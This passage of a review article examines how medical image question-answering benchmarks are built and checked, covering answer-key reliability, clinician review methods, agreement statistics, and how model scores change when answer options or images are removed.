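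Public labels can be even less reliable. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the labels of two large collections with the judgments of two board-certified radiologists on a subset of 120 images. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. In 40 of the 47 cases where the radiologists disagreed with each other, one accepted the labeled disease and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make it out.

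### Consensus, follow-up and biopsy

A second reader can reduce disagreement. At the German hospital where two pathologists had to confirm every melanoma, the panel disagreed with 5.7% of diagnoses, compared with 17% to 20% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used immunohistochemistry routinely, which may explain part of the difference.

Voting does not always produce a consensus. For the 72 lesions on which fewer than five panelists agreed, the most experienced pathologist decided alone. That pathologist called more lesions invasive, and fewer non-invasive, than anyone else on the panel, so one person's threshold determined the reference answers for the lesions with the least agreement. A Dutch panel was more cautious with a stain used in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Diagnostic impact and reproducibility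 of p53 immunohistochemistry in Barrett's oesophagus* reports that three readers had to agree unanimously, while larger groups needed 70% or 75% agreement. Four more pathologists reviewed any slide that fell short, and if there was still no consensus, the panel recorded it as equivocal. A benchmark developer could leave such slides out or make "cannot tell" the correct answer.

A majority can also be wrong. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) report that four of five newly certified radiologists missed a lung scan question on the exam, so a vote among the five would have produced the wrong answer key.

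Better evidence often comes from outside the image. A biopsy can identify a tumor, and a scan two years later can show that a lung nodule has not grown. In the Dutch salivary gland study, three independent readings of the H&E slides agreed in 68% of 573 cases. For the rest, the pathologists met and could consult other stains, genetic tests and clinical records. They reached a diagnosis in 99% of all 685 cases in the full set and classified seven tumors as indeterminate.

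A biopsy can confirm that the answer key is correct for the patient, even if the answer isn't visible in the image. *The Utility of Computed Tomography of the Chest*, a study of 50 patients with acute leukemia, reports that CT found abnormalities in 14 of 17 patients whose chest X-ray was normal, although four of these were not clinically important. Of 22 patients with fluid around the lungs or heart on CT, 13 had no pleural effusion on the X-ray. If a developer used the CT result as the answer key for "Is there a pleural effusion on this X-ray?", a careful radiologist would be marked wrong for describing the X-ray accurately. Even after other tests have established the answer, a clinician still has to check that someone could reach it from the image and question alone.

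### Do clinicians ever diagnose from an image alone?

Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* that doctors routinely combine what they see with the patient's history and earlier reports. Mishra and colleagues surveyed 50 clinicians in India and Thailand, and 87.2% were concerned that medical VQA systems lacked patient history or medical knowledge. The most serious objection to the covered-options criterion is that a benchmark that rejects every question needing context will select for artificial tasks.

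Questions about the type of scan, the organ or the color of a structure are the easiest to write with one clear answer, but 78.7% of the clinicians surveyed considered basic questions of this kind trivial. If a developer removed every ambiguous question without replacing it, the benchmark could end up full of these basic questions.

The criterion does not require this, because the question stem can include the patient's history or a stain result. Including this information makes the task more like clinical work and can reduce several defensible answers to one.

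But the text then contains part of the answer, as when fever and cough pointed to infection. In the *CheXthought* data, readers who mentioned the clinical context agreed with the original report more often than those who did not. The difference was largest for pneumothorax, at 16 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues note that the stated reason for the X-ray often names or strongly implies this diagnosis, for example when a patient becomes breathless after a procedure. When they compared readers of the same image, the average difference was only 1.4 points, and mentioning the context was associated with lower agreement almost as often as with higher agreement. The original report is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because its author had the same context.

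Miki and colleagues tested four models on 327 questions from the Japanese radiology board examination, with and without the images. Candidates need at least five years of radiology training, and nearly every question includes images. The official answers are not public, so at least three board-certified radiologists agreed on each answer. The team excluded questions on which the radiologists could not agree, including two of the 96 from the 2025 examination.

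The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 85.3% of the questions correctly with the images and 74.3% without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 74.6% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models could get most of their score from the text alone, on questions that radiologists consider a serious test of their specialty. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

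Gemini 3 Pro answered 72 of the 94 questions from 2025 correctly (77%) without seeing any images. Five radiologists who had just passed the examination averaged 72% with the images, though they reconstructed their answers three months later, partly from memory. The images helped the model, which got 83 questions right with the correct images and 65 with images from other questions. Even so, Miki and colleagues acknowledge that image interpretation is hard to isolate in an examination designed to combine text and images.

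Question 60 shows why the text is hard to remove. A woman in her thirties is 13 weeks pregnant and may have an ovarian tumor. Her MRI shows a cyst with a solid lump on its wall, which usually suggests cancer. The answer is an endometriotic cyst, a benign cyst lined with tissue like the lining of the womb. Pregnancy hormones can make that tissue swell into lumps that look malignant. Without the pregnancy in the stem, a radiologist would have good reason to answer "cancer", so the question has one answer only if the stem mentions it. But the pregnancy also hints at the answer to anyone who knows about this effect, even without the images. Two of the five radiologists got the question wrong. All four models got it right, although GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the lump, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

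## How do clinicians check the questions, and how many fail?

A clinician reviewing benchmark questions usually works from a spreadsheet or web page that shows the image, the question, any answer options and the answer key together. The clinician decides whether the key is right and whether the question is worth asking, then enters a score. If several people review the same question, the team settles disagreements by a vote or keeps only the questions nobody objected to. The team then deletes questions with low scores.

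This kind of review can catch wrong answer keys and badly worded stems. It does not test whether a clinician could answer the question with the options covered, because the reviewer never has to find the answer.

### Approving an answer and finding one

A reviewer who sees the key *k* and accepts it has shown that *k* belongs to *A*(*x*, *q*), the set of answers that competent clinicians would accept, but not that *k* is its only member, which the criterion also requires. Suppose a hazy patch on a chest X-ray could be infection or bleeding, and the key is "pneumonia". The reviewer agrees that pneumonia can look like this and passes the item. The same reviewer could also have passed it if the key had been "pulmonary hemorrhage".

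To test the criterion, clinicians have to attempt the question blind:

1. A clinician sees only the image and the stem, and writes down an answer, along with any other answer that would be just as good. "Cannot tell" is allowed.
2. Two more clinicians do the same independently.
3. The team reveals the key. Anyone with a different answer says whether they now withdraw it or still defend it.
4. The team reveals the options and checks that exactly one of them matches the agreed answer.

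If all three clinicians write "cannot tell", *A* is probably empty. If one still defends a different answer after seeing the key and the other two accept the key, *A* probably contains at least two answers. If all three stand by the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If a clinician withdraws an answer after seeing the key, it was only a misreading, and the item can stay.

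Suppose two diagnoses fit an image equally well, and three clinicians who haven't seen the answer key each write down one at random. All three will match the key only one time in eight. If they had seen the key first, all three would probably have approved the question.

Blind attempts take longer, and someone has to decide whether "right lung" and "right upper lobe" are the same answer. Clinicians also make mistakes outside their own specialty. Sun, Si and colleagues (2025) report in *CPathAgent* that expert pathologists scored 71.8% on part of PathMMU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions other experts had already validated. They suggest that the pathologists lost marks because individuals often specialize and struggle with unfamiliar cases. Faulty questions may also explain some of the lost marks. Asking the pathologists whether they stood by their answers would help separate the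 two causes.

The radiologists who worked out answers to the Japanese board examination for Miki and colleagues had no official answer key to approve. They could see the answer options, however, so this did not test whether they could answer without them.

### PathOPEN's ratings

Two pathologists wrote the questions in PathOPEN, and Naeem and colleagues recruited five others to rate them. Each rater received 46 or 47 spreadsheet rows, each containing one image and all the questions for that case, with the answers filled in. Some cases have three images, often at different magnifications, and each question had to fit all of them. Because each image had its own row, a rater could in principle notice that an answer was not visible at low magnification.

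For open-ended questions, the raters gave the keyed answer two scores:

| Score | Reasoning | Use of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct on most of the important details | Uses the image to answer the question directly |
| 1 | Partly correct, or leaves out important details | Uses the image a little but relies on the text |
| 0 | Incorrect, or about a minor or unrelated point | Ignores the image or uses irrelevant parts of it |
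| −1 | The rater cannot understand or judge the item | The rater cannot understand or judge the item |

Raters scored the yes/no questions only on whether answering them takes both the text and the image. This score does not cover whether "yes" or "no" is correct, so a question with the wrong answer key could still get full marks.

The raters also scored the wrong answers by how close they came to being right. They rated 14% of the multiple-choice distractors as near misses and 61% as far misses. But the scale has no score for a distractor that is correct, so a pathologist who thought two options were equally good would have had to call one a near miss or enter −1. The review was therefore poorly suited to finding questions with more than one correct answer, even though the raters looked at every distractor.

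#### The comparison with PathVQA

The same five pathologists rated questions from PathVQA, which He and colleagues made from captions using grammar rules. The spreadsheets did not show which dataset each question came from, but the raters could probably still guess, because open-ended questions average 18.7 words in PathOPEN and 7.8 in PathVQA. The raters were also investigators on the project.

For reasoning, the average score was 1.90 for PathOPEN and 1.14 for PathVQA. For the yes/no questions, the averages were 1.96 and 0.90. These averages include the −1 ratings, which mark questions the raters could not judge. Without them, the averages are about 1.92 and 1.60 for reasoning, and 1.96 and 1.88 for the yes/no questions. Almost the whole yes/no gap therefore comes from PathVQA questions rated −1.

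The raters entered −1 for reasoning in 111 of 624 PathVQA ratings (17.8%) and 5 of 686 PathOPEN ratings (0.7%). For the yes/no questions, they entered −1 on 17 of 50 from PathVQA (34%) and none of 230 from PathOPEN.

The −1 rate is PathOPEN's closest estimate of how many questions have no answer, but a rater might use −1 for a vague stem, an unreadable image or a subject they did not know well enough. The PathVQA items were also not a random sample. Naeem and colleagues kept only images in which software found more than ten cell nuclei, then dropped the shortest questions and answers, which removed 86% of the remaining open-ended pairs. The 50 yes/no questions were the first eligible ones in the files.

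The rate also varied widely between raters. One pathologist entered −1 for the reasoning of 3.3% of their PathVQA items, and another did so for 40.2%. They rated different items, but each rated more than 100, so the items alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The raters probably had different standards for what is impossible to judge, but nobody can check this because each item had only one rater. A different set of pathologists could have produced a failure rate well above or below 17.8%.

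Naeem and colleagues used the ratings to describe PathOPEN, and all 157 cases are in the published dataset.

### Reviews that reject questions

The highest rejection rate comes from PathMMU-HR², a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built to test models on large areas of tissue. Each image is 16,000 pixels wide, or about 4 millimeters at a common scanning resolution, so a model has to zoom in and out as a pathologist would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. After a filter had removed those that language models could answer from the text alone, three pathologists with more than ten years' experience checked the remaining 2,200. They rejected a question if it failed any of four conditions:

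- it is clinically relevant
- the answer provided is accurate
- answering it requires combining several magnifications
- it fits standard pathology practice

The pathologists kept 1,688 questions and rejected 512, or 23%. That is a high rate for questions that had already passed an automatic filter, but it includes questions that failed any of the four conditions. A question with one clear answer would fail if a single magnification were enough to find it, and a question with two good answers could pass if the pathologists agreed with the one provided. The share of questions that fail the covered-options criterion could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

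#### Solvable from the image

*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) is a radiology benchmark of image pairs that look clearly different to a radiologist but that an AI image encoder represents similarly. The language model GPT-4 used the captions of each pair to write one two-option question with a different correct answer for each image. A radiologist then scored every item from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance to clinical practice or research, and language.

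A question counted as correct only if it could be solved from the individual image alone. This condition addresses the usual problem with questions made from captions, that the answer may come from a biopsy or another scan. Any fault in correctness meant a score of 1, and a pair stayed only if both of its items scored at least 5, so a well-written question could not make up for a wrong answer key. The radiologist also revised the wording of the 352 questions in the final benchmark.

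Still, a question that can be solved with two options may have several correct answers without them. Suppose an X-ray shows a stent and an old fracture, and the question is "What does the image show?" with the options "a stent" and "an aneurysm". The radiologist can solve it from the image, but only because the fracture is not listed. A question can also meet the condition when the image gives away the answer, as in one published item where the correct answer is printed on the image next to an arrow.

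#### Two votes for "ambiguous"

CareQA-Vision takes its questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine and nursing. Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Aloe-Vision*, used a language model to translate the questions and make some of them open-ended, then checked the results by hand. A fair exam question can have several correct answers once its options are removed.

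Four medical experts later reviewed the open-ended medical questions. Their main task was to mark a model's answers so that the team could compare their marks with those of automatic graders. They could also label a question "ambiguous", for example if poor rewording had left it with several valid answers. The team removed three of the 108 questions (3%) because at least two experts had given them this label.

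The label describes one of the three ways to fail the covered-options criterion, which makes this review more relevant than most. But the experts saw the official answer next to the model's answer while marking, and nobody asked them to look for alternatives. The two-vote rule can also miss ambiguous questions, since not every expert saw every question. If each expert notices a truly ambiguous question half the time, the chance that at least two label it is 69% when four experts see it, but 25% when only two do.

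The low rate may still be partly real, because medical experts had curated the original exam questions. Guasch-Martí and colleagues inspected two older datasets, VQA-RAD and PathVQA, by hand and left both out of their tests because of problems such as wrong answers and questions that do not depend on the image.

#### Wrong keys in VQA-RAD

Pan, He and colleagues (2021), in *MuVAM*, had medical imaging experts review each question in VQA-RAD. The experts changed the published answer to "Is there an acute bleed present?" from "necrotic tissue" to "yes", the answer to "How wide is the cardiac shadow?" from "no" to "less than half the thorax", and the answer to "Is there contrast present in the bowel?" from "in the bowel" to "yes".

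A reader can easily tell from the text alone that these published keys are wrong, because they do not fit the questions. "In the bowel" looks like the answer to "Where is the contrast?", so a trainee may have reworded the question without the answer being updated. Finding a key that fits the question but not the image requires a clinician to look at the image. Pan and colleagues do not say how many keys of either kind they corrected.

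The team's own model beat a rival by 0.6 percentage points on the original test set and by 6.2 points on the corrected version. Wrong answer keys may not explain all of this difference, because the team also repaired 48 test items whose answers were missing from the list the models chose from.

### Approving a list of findings instead of questions

Having clinicians review every item becomes expensive when a benchmark has tens of thousands of them. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, generated 33,870 questions from the scans and private radiology reports of cancer patients, without having clinicians review each one. For some of the questions, clinicians approved a list of findings that a reader should be able to assess from a scan. One such finding might be whether a liver lesion has a bright rim.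 Software filled in each patient's answer from the report. A language model wrote the other questions directly from the reports, and an automatic check confirmed that the report supported each answer.

Even if scans can show a type of finding, it may not be visible in a particular patient. The rim may be too faint, or the radiologist who wrote the report may have relied on an earlier scan. Unlike a radiologist, the models received 144 slices of each scan tiled into a single picture, with at most about 128 by 128 pixels per slice. They did especially badly on questions about the size of liver lesions on CT, where five models averaged 29.5%, only 9 points above chance. A small lesion that a radiologist could measure on the original scan may cover only a few pixels in the tiled picture.

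Liu and colleagues then replaced the images with a blank picture and tested three models again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores overall. On the questions written directly from reports, its accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points in all five sets of scans. On the lung CT questions from the approved list, its accuracy rose from 56% with the images to 73% without them. The accuracy of Google's MedGemma fell by 29 points on the liver CT questions written from reports.

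A finding can be easy to see and also easy to guess, for example if most patients in the set have it, so these results do not show that the clinicians approved the wrong findings. Clinicians who approve a list of visible findings are checking whether the image contains the answer. Whether a question requires the image has to be checked separately. The reports were private, so the models could not have memorized the questions. Their scores without images must have come from general medical knowledge, common answers or clues in the wording.

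The tiled pictures may also have been too poor for Claude to use. Liu and colleagues point out that MedGemma gained from the same liver pictures. That is good evidence that they contain usable information, but it does not show whether the lung pictures do.

A large drop in score without the image can also be misleading. In *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report testing OpenAI's GPT-5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. On the liver CT questions written from reports, it scored 40.6% with the image and 15.9% without, and they concluded that these questions need the image. But random guessing would score 31.5%. The model scored only 9 points above that with the image, and well over half of the 25-point drop came from it scoring below chance without the image.

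### Which reviews test the criterion?

None of these six reviews is a full test of the covered-options criterion. Two of them cover part of it.

| Review | Who checked | Result | Does it test the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathOPEN | Five pathologists, one per item | 0.7% of reasoning ratings were −1 | No. It tests correctness and use of the image |
| PathMMU-HR² | Three pathologists | 512 of 2,200 rejected | No. It tests correctness, relevance and the need for several magnifications |
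| MediConfusion | One radiologist | 352 questions kept | Partly. The image has to be enough, but the options are visible |
| CareQA-Vision | Two to four experts per item | 3 of 108 removed | Partly. Experts could report ambiguity, but they saw the key |
| VQA-RAD correction | Medical imaging experts | Wrong keys corrected, no total | No. It tests correctness |
| Oncology benchmark | Clinicians, for the list of findings | No review of single items | No. It tests whether a type of finding is visible |

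The original VQA-RAD project came closer in one respect, because a second trainee answered a colleague's questions, though with caption information to help.

The failure rates in the table are not comparable, because the reviewers applied different criteria to different kinds of questions. A higher rate may reflect a stricter review rather than worse questions.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

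When two people review the same items, developers often report Cohen's kappa, but it can be misleading when nearly every item passes. Suppose reviewers A and B check 100 items:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 95 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 95 items, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.95. A passes 97% of the items and B passes 98%. If they did this at random, they would both pass 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506 of them and both fail 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.9512. Then

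κ = (0.95 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) ≈ −0.02,

which is slightly worse than chance, even though the reviewers agreed on 95% of the items. If half of the items had been bad and the reviewers had still agreed on 95 of them, kappa would have been about 0.90.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, it uses 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the reviewers pass. Here π is 0.975, chance agreement is about 0.05, and AC1 is about 0.95. This looks much better, even though the reviewers failed five items between them and never failed the same one. A rule that requires two votes to remove an item would have kept all five. For a benchmark developer, the most useful number is often a simple count of how many of the items that one reviewer failed the other failed too.

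PathOPEN has an example of this pattern. Naeem and colleagues had two vision-language models score the items with the pathologists' rubrics. On the yes/no questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL gave the same score as the pathologist 95.2% of the time, with a kappa of −0.022 and an AC1 of 0.984. (Ordinary AC1 cannot be higher than the raw agreement, so this must be a version that gives partial credit for close scores.) About 97% of the scores were in one category, so a model that gave every question full marks would have agreed with the pathologist about as often. The 95.2% is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-VL can recognize a bad question.

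The scores for wrong answers are more informative, because the pathologists used the whole scale. Across 24 comparisons, agreement (kappa) between a model and the pathologists was always below 0.26. When rating how close each wrong answer was to being right, Qwen3-VL agreed with the pathologist 41% of the time and InternVL3.5 33%. The pathologists rated about half of these answers as far misses, so always choosing "far miss" would have agreed with them more often than either model did.

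Language models did better at a simpler task, checking whether a model's answer matched the official one. In the CareQA-Vision study, the experts' agreement on this was 0.796, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for several raters and missing ratings. Adding the majority vote of three language models as another rater raised alpha slightly, to 0.812. This task mostly requires comparing two pieces of text, whereas judging whether a distractor is nearly right, or as good as the key, requires interpreting the image.

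The poor match in PathOPEN may not be due entirely to the models. Two pathologists might also disagree about what counts as a near miss, and one rating per item is too few to show how well a model could be expected to do.

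## What happens when the answer options are taken away?

Deleting the answer options and asking the question again is a direct way to find out how much the question depends on them. The correct option becomes the answer key, and the stem often needs only a small change, such as from "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each exam question this way and leave the patient's history unchanged.

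Removing the answer options does not work for questions like "Which of the following statements about pneumothorax is true?", or for those that ask for an exception or the least likely diagnosis, because without the options they have many correct answers. Developers have to find and remove these questions first, usually with software when there are thousands of questions to check.

### Screening questions without a clinician

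The simplest way to find questions that depend on their options is to search the text for telltale phrases. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that dropped such questions, with "Which of the following..." as the typical sign. That phrase alone is a poor guide, since it also appears in many questions that work well after rewording.

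In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to sort more than 38,000 exam questions by structure. They reserved the open-ended format for questions that a reader could answer from the text alone, and applied their strictest filter to it. Six medical experts then marked models' answers to a sample of these questions and could discard any question they found unclear or invalid. The experts discarded the question for 167 of 1,200 answers (14%). This is only a rough failure rate, because some of the discarded questions were just out of date and a question could come up more than once, but it is still high for questions that had passed a filter.

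One of the converted questions describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and a large pelvic mass, and asks which lab results and diagnosis to expect. The answer key is "anaemia, uterine myomas". The original options showed that "lab results" meant a blood count. Without them, a doctor could reasonably answer "low ferritin and fibroids". Fibroids are the same as myomas, but low ferritin (a sign of low iron stores) is a different lab result from anemia.

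Cocchieri and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, which can make finer distinctions than a text search, to decide which questions they could convert. It kept 1,259 of 1,273 questions from MedQA, which come from the US licensing examination, but only about 3,000 of 4,183 from MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams. MedQA questions average 118 words, compared with 14 for MedMCQA. A long case history probably narrows down the answer, while a short factual question often needs the options to narrow it down.

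The screen for MedQA-OE, another open-ended version of MedQA, comes closest to the covered-options criterion. A language model checks questions that may depend on their options or on a missing picture. It rejects those that need an absent image or heart tracing, those that ask for an exception or the least likely option, and those that a reader could not answer from the question alone. The last condition is almost the same as the covered-options criterion, but the screen keeps uncertain cases.

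All of these screens work from text, so they mostly catch questions that fail the loose version of the cover test. The NBME's pseudogout item, whose key is ibuprofen, converts easily into "What is the most appropriate drug treatment?", although a doctor could also defend colchicine. For image questions, the screens also miss any fault that depends on the image. A vision-language model could inspect the image, but then the screen would rely on the ability that the benchmark measures.

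### The same scans in three formats

Question formats are hard to compare when each one uses different questions. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using fixed templates to turn the same expert labels into open-ended, yes/no and four-option questions. The benchmark has 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images, each labeled with the body region and either one abnormality or "normal". In four-option questions about anatomy, the wrong options are other body regions. In those about pathology, they are plausible diseases of the same region, and "no pathology seen" is always an option.

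These are the scores, in percent, of five of the twelve models tested:

| Model | Anatomy: open | Anatomy: yes/no | Anatomy: multiple choice | Pathology: open | Pathology: yes/no | Pathology: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.3 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 15.8 | 61.6 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 79.2 | 88.8 | 21.1 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 56.6 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 11.7 | 60.2 | 47.1 |
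| MedGemma-4B | 62.9 | 79.5 | 84.8 | 30.6 | 65.8 | 36.8 |
| Lingshu-32B | 45.2 | 83.8 | 89.3 | 14.4 | 67.6 | 31.7 |

The yes/no scores are averages over two sets of equal size, one where the correct answer is always "yes" and one where it is always "no", so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, but the differences between formats are still informative.

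Every model scored higher on multiple choice than on open-ended questions. For GPT-5 the gap on pathology is 25.4 percentage points, but random guessing could account for most of it. Setting the formula for guessing, *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, equal to 0.412 gives

*p* = (0.412 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.216.

GPT-5's corrected score is therefore 21.6%, only about 6 points above its open-ended score. The remaining gap is about 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 for InternVL. The two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, have corrected scores below their open-ended scores. MedGemma's corrected score is 15.7%, about half its open-ended score.

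The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it does not know the answer. A model that favors particular distractors will do worse than random guessing. Butsanets and colleagues found some evidence of this in a separate test, where they varied how often "no pathology seen" appeared among the options. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 60.9% when the option was never included to 50.2% when it always was, while a smaller InternVL model's accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that medical models are biased toward finding something wrong with the patient.

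#### Why the anatomy gap is so large

Anatomy is the easier subject, but guessing explains much less of the gap between its multiple-choice and open-ended scores. Correcting GPT-5's multiple-choice score of 89.3% for guessing lowers it to 85.7%, still 41 points above its open-ended score. A model that can pick "knee" from a list of body regions should have little trouble naming it without the list.

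The wording of the open questions explains a good part of this. GPT-5 answered 64% of questions correctly when asked which body part or region the image showed, and 27% when asked for an organ or a "specific anatomical structure". The expected answer to the second kind was still a region, such as the abdomen. On "What specific anatomical structure is highlighted?" GPT-5 scored 8%. The templates were used with different images, so some of this difference could be chance, but all five models with published scores for each template did worse on that question than on "Which part of the body does this image belong to?"

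Butsanets and colleagues also saw models answer "bladder" or "uterus" when the key was "abdomen". If the bladder is visible, "bladder" is a sensible answer to a question about a specific structure. This mismatch between structure and region doesn't appear in the multiple-choice version because all of its options are regions.

The pathology questions have a similar weakness. Each image has only one label, as Butsanets and colleagues acknowledge, but a knee scan can show both a torn meniscus and excess fluid. A model that names the unlabeled finding would lose the point. The question "What abnormality is present in this scan?" also has a false premise if the image is normal, as 28.1% of the benchmark's images are. The multiple-choice version at least includes the option "no pathology seen", which makes clear that the scan could be normal.

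Yes/no questions can also misrepresent a model's ability. When asked only whether a scan was abnormal, GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%, both below the 28.1% that answering "no" every time would have scored. Butsanets and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models reluctant to report abnormalities. Whatever the cause, a radiologist would not conclude from these scores that Gemini is worse at detecting disease than someone who hasn't seen the scan.

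### Do different formats rank models the same way?

Even if multiple choice inflates scores, it could still rank models correctly. PathOPEN offers some evidence because it has questions in all three formats about the same pathology cases. Naeem and colleagues tested six small models, which averaged 42.4% on the five-option questions and 62.7% on the yes/no questions. After correction for guessing, these scores become about 28% and 25%, so the yes/no questions were not really easier.

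The models' rankings on multiple-choice and open questions correlated at 0.54 on PathOPEN (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). With results averaged across three datasets per format, the correlation was 0.20. Patho-R1, a model trained for pathology, came first on multiple-choice questions and fifth on open ones.

With only six models, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures are compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. The multiple-choice and open-ended questions behind the 0.20 also came from different datasets, except in PathOPEN, where the pathologists still wrote separate questions for each format.

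The scoring may also have affected the models' ranking. Naeem and colleagues graded open answers by their word overlap (token F1) with reference answers that average about 23 words. Models that normally give bare answers could write only 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. LLaVA-Med, which could write 96 tokens, ranked second on open questions and fifth on multiple choice.

Studies of non-medical images have found weak correlations as well. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on five datasets and changed only the layout of the options, such as "(a)" instead of "A." On one dataset, changing the layout moved a model between second-to-last and first place and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Choosing a letter from a list is evidently a separate skill, and some models are bad at it for reasons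 unrelated to the image.

### The same gap without images

Text-based tests show a gap too. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 1,035 written cases. The models received the findings over several messages and then gave a diagnosis. They averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without. Every model did worse without options on each of the five datasets.

These cases contain no images, so difficulty in reading a scan cannot explain the gap. If all the questions had four options, the guessing formula would reduce 76.9% to about 69%, leaving a gap of 12 points. The raw gap ranged from 14 points on MedMCQA to 35 on a public set of skin cases.

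### Grading free-text answers

Some of the gap may come from grading. Exact matching would reject "fibroids" when the key is "myomas", so many developers ask a language model whether the answer and the key mean the same thing.

Butsanets and colleagues used Mistral Large to grade the answers. They gave it the question, the key and the answer, but not the image, and told it to accept answers that had a similar meaning to the key or were another interpretation of it. Two reviewers checked 380 of its decisions without knowing which model had answered or what Mistral had decided. Its decisions matched theirs 90.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

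Agreement varied by subject. It was 94% with both reviewers on anatomy, but only 81% and 77% on pathology. Roughly one pathology decision in five was therefore open to dispute, while the open-ended pathology scores of GPT-5 and Lingshu differ by only 1.4 points. The reviewers' verdicts also depended on how Butsanets and colleagues counted some answers. They counted an answer as correct if it was more precise than the key, and as incorrect if the reviewer did not know, which happened in about 6% of cases.

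Partial answers are harder to grade than synonyms. In the Polish study, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which a human expert had disagreed with a unanimous panel of seven AI judges. When an answer was right but less specific than the answer key, neither the experts nor the AI judges followed a consistent rule. When an answer contained the expected information along with an error, experts tended to mark it wrong and AI judges tended to accept it.

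The most relevant disagreements were over answers that fit a different but valid reading of the question. The experts accepted these answers if they had no serious errors, but the AI judges usually rejected them because they did not match the answer key. On such questions, automatic judging counts a fault in the question as an error by the model.

Fang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the answers without seeing the key, by picking the original option that best matched each free-text diagnosis. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of these decisions and picked the same option in 80.7% of their ratings, but they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the judge had accepted. This suggests that the 57.0% score is somewhat too high. However, a good diagnosis that was not among the options would count as wrong, which lowers the score. Cocchieri and colleagues added a second step for such cases,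 in which another model decides whether an unlisted answer is correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of those decisions and found about 81% fully correct.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Besides random guessing and grading errors, there are three main reasons why a model might do better with options.

The first explanation is that recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. A model may be unable to name a rare foot injury but recognize the name in a list. Researchers could test this by showing each option alone and asking whether it is correct, so that the model can't compare it with the others. RadImageNet-VQA's yes/no questions come close to this test. GPT-5 correctly answered "yes" 54.9% of the time when a question named the true abnormality, and was wrong 31.7% of the time when it named a false one, which shows some recognition but not much. On anatomy questions,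 the figures were 72.4% and 18.2%, so recognition could explain more of the gap there.

Options also allow elimination, where a model rejects the distractors without knowing the answer. Guo and colleagues express the chance that a model picks the correct option despite faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*,

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the share of the time it guesses at random, and *s* is how often it otherwise prefers the correct option. If a model guesses half the time on four-option questions, and weak distractors lead it to the correct option in 60% of the remaining cases, it will be right 42.5% of the time. The usual correction for guessing assumes 25%.

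Replacing weak distractors with strong ones should lower a score that depends on elimination and leave the open-ended score unchanged. Lasik and colleagues instead replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". A model that can rule out every distractor should still get these questions right. On the Polish final examination for doctors, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B, the best model they tested, fell from 88.3% to 52.8%. It had evidently chosen many correct options without being able to rule out all the others, which suggests that it recognized the answer or picked whichever option looked best. But the accuracy of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% because it chose the new option too readily, so a fair version of this test also needs questions where "none" is wrong.

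The third explanation is that some questions have no single answer without their options. Neither change to the options can detect this. Clinicians would have to attempt the open-ended questions without seeing the answers, and researchers could then compare the gap on questions where the clinicians' answers match the key with the gap on the rest. If the gap nearly disappears where they match, faulty questions were the main cause. If it stays the same, the models depend on the options to recognize or eliminate answers. The clinicians should also answer the multiple-choice version, because people too can recognize more than they can recall.

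In ROUNDS, GPT-5-mini correctly answered all 99 cases in a set written by dermatologists when given options, and 84.8% without them. As a first attempt, a dermatologist could spend an afternoon reading the 15 cases marked wrong and deciding whether the model's own diagnosis was wrong or just missing from the list.

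## How well do models score when the image is removed?

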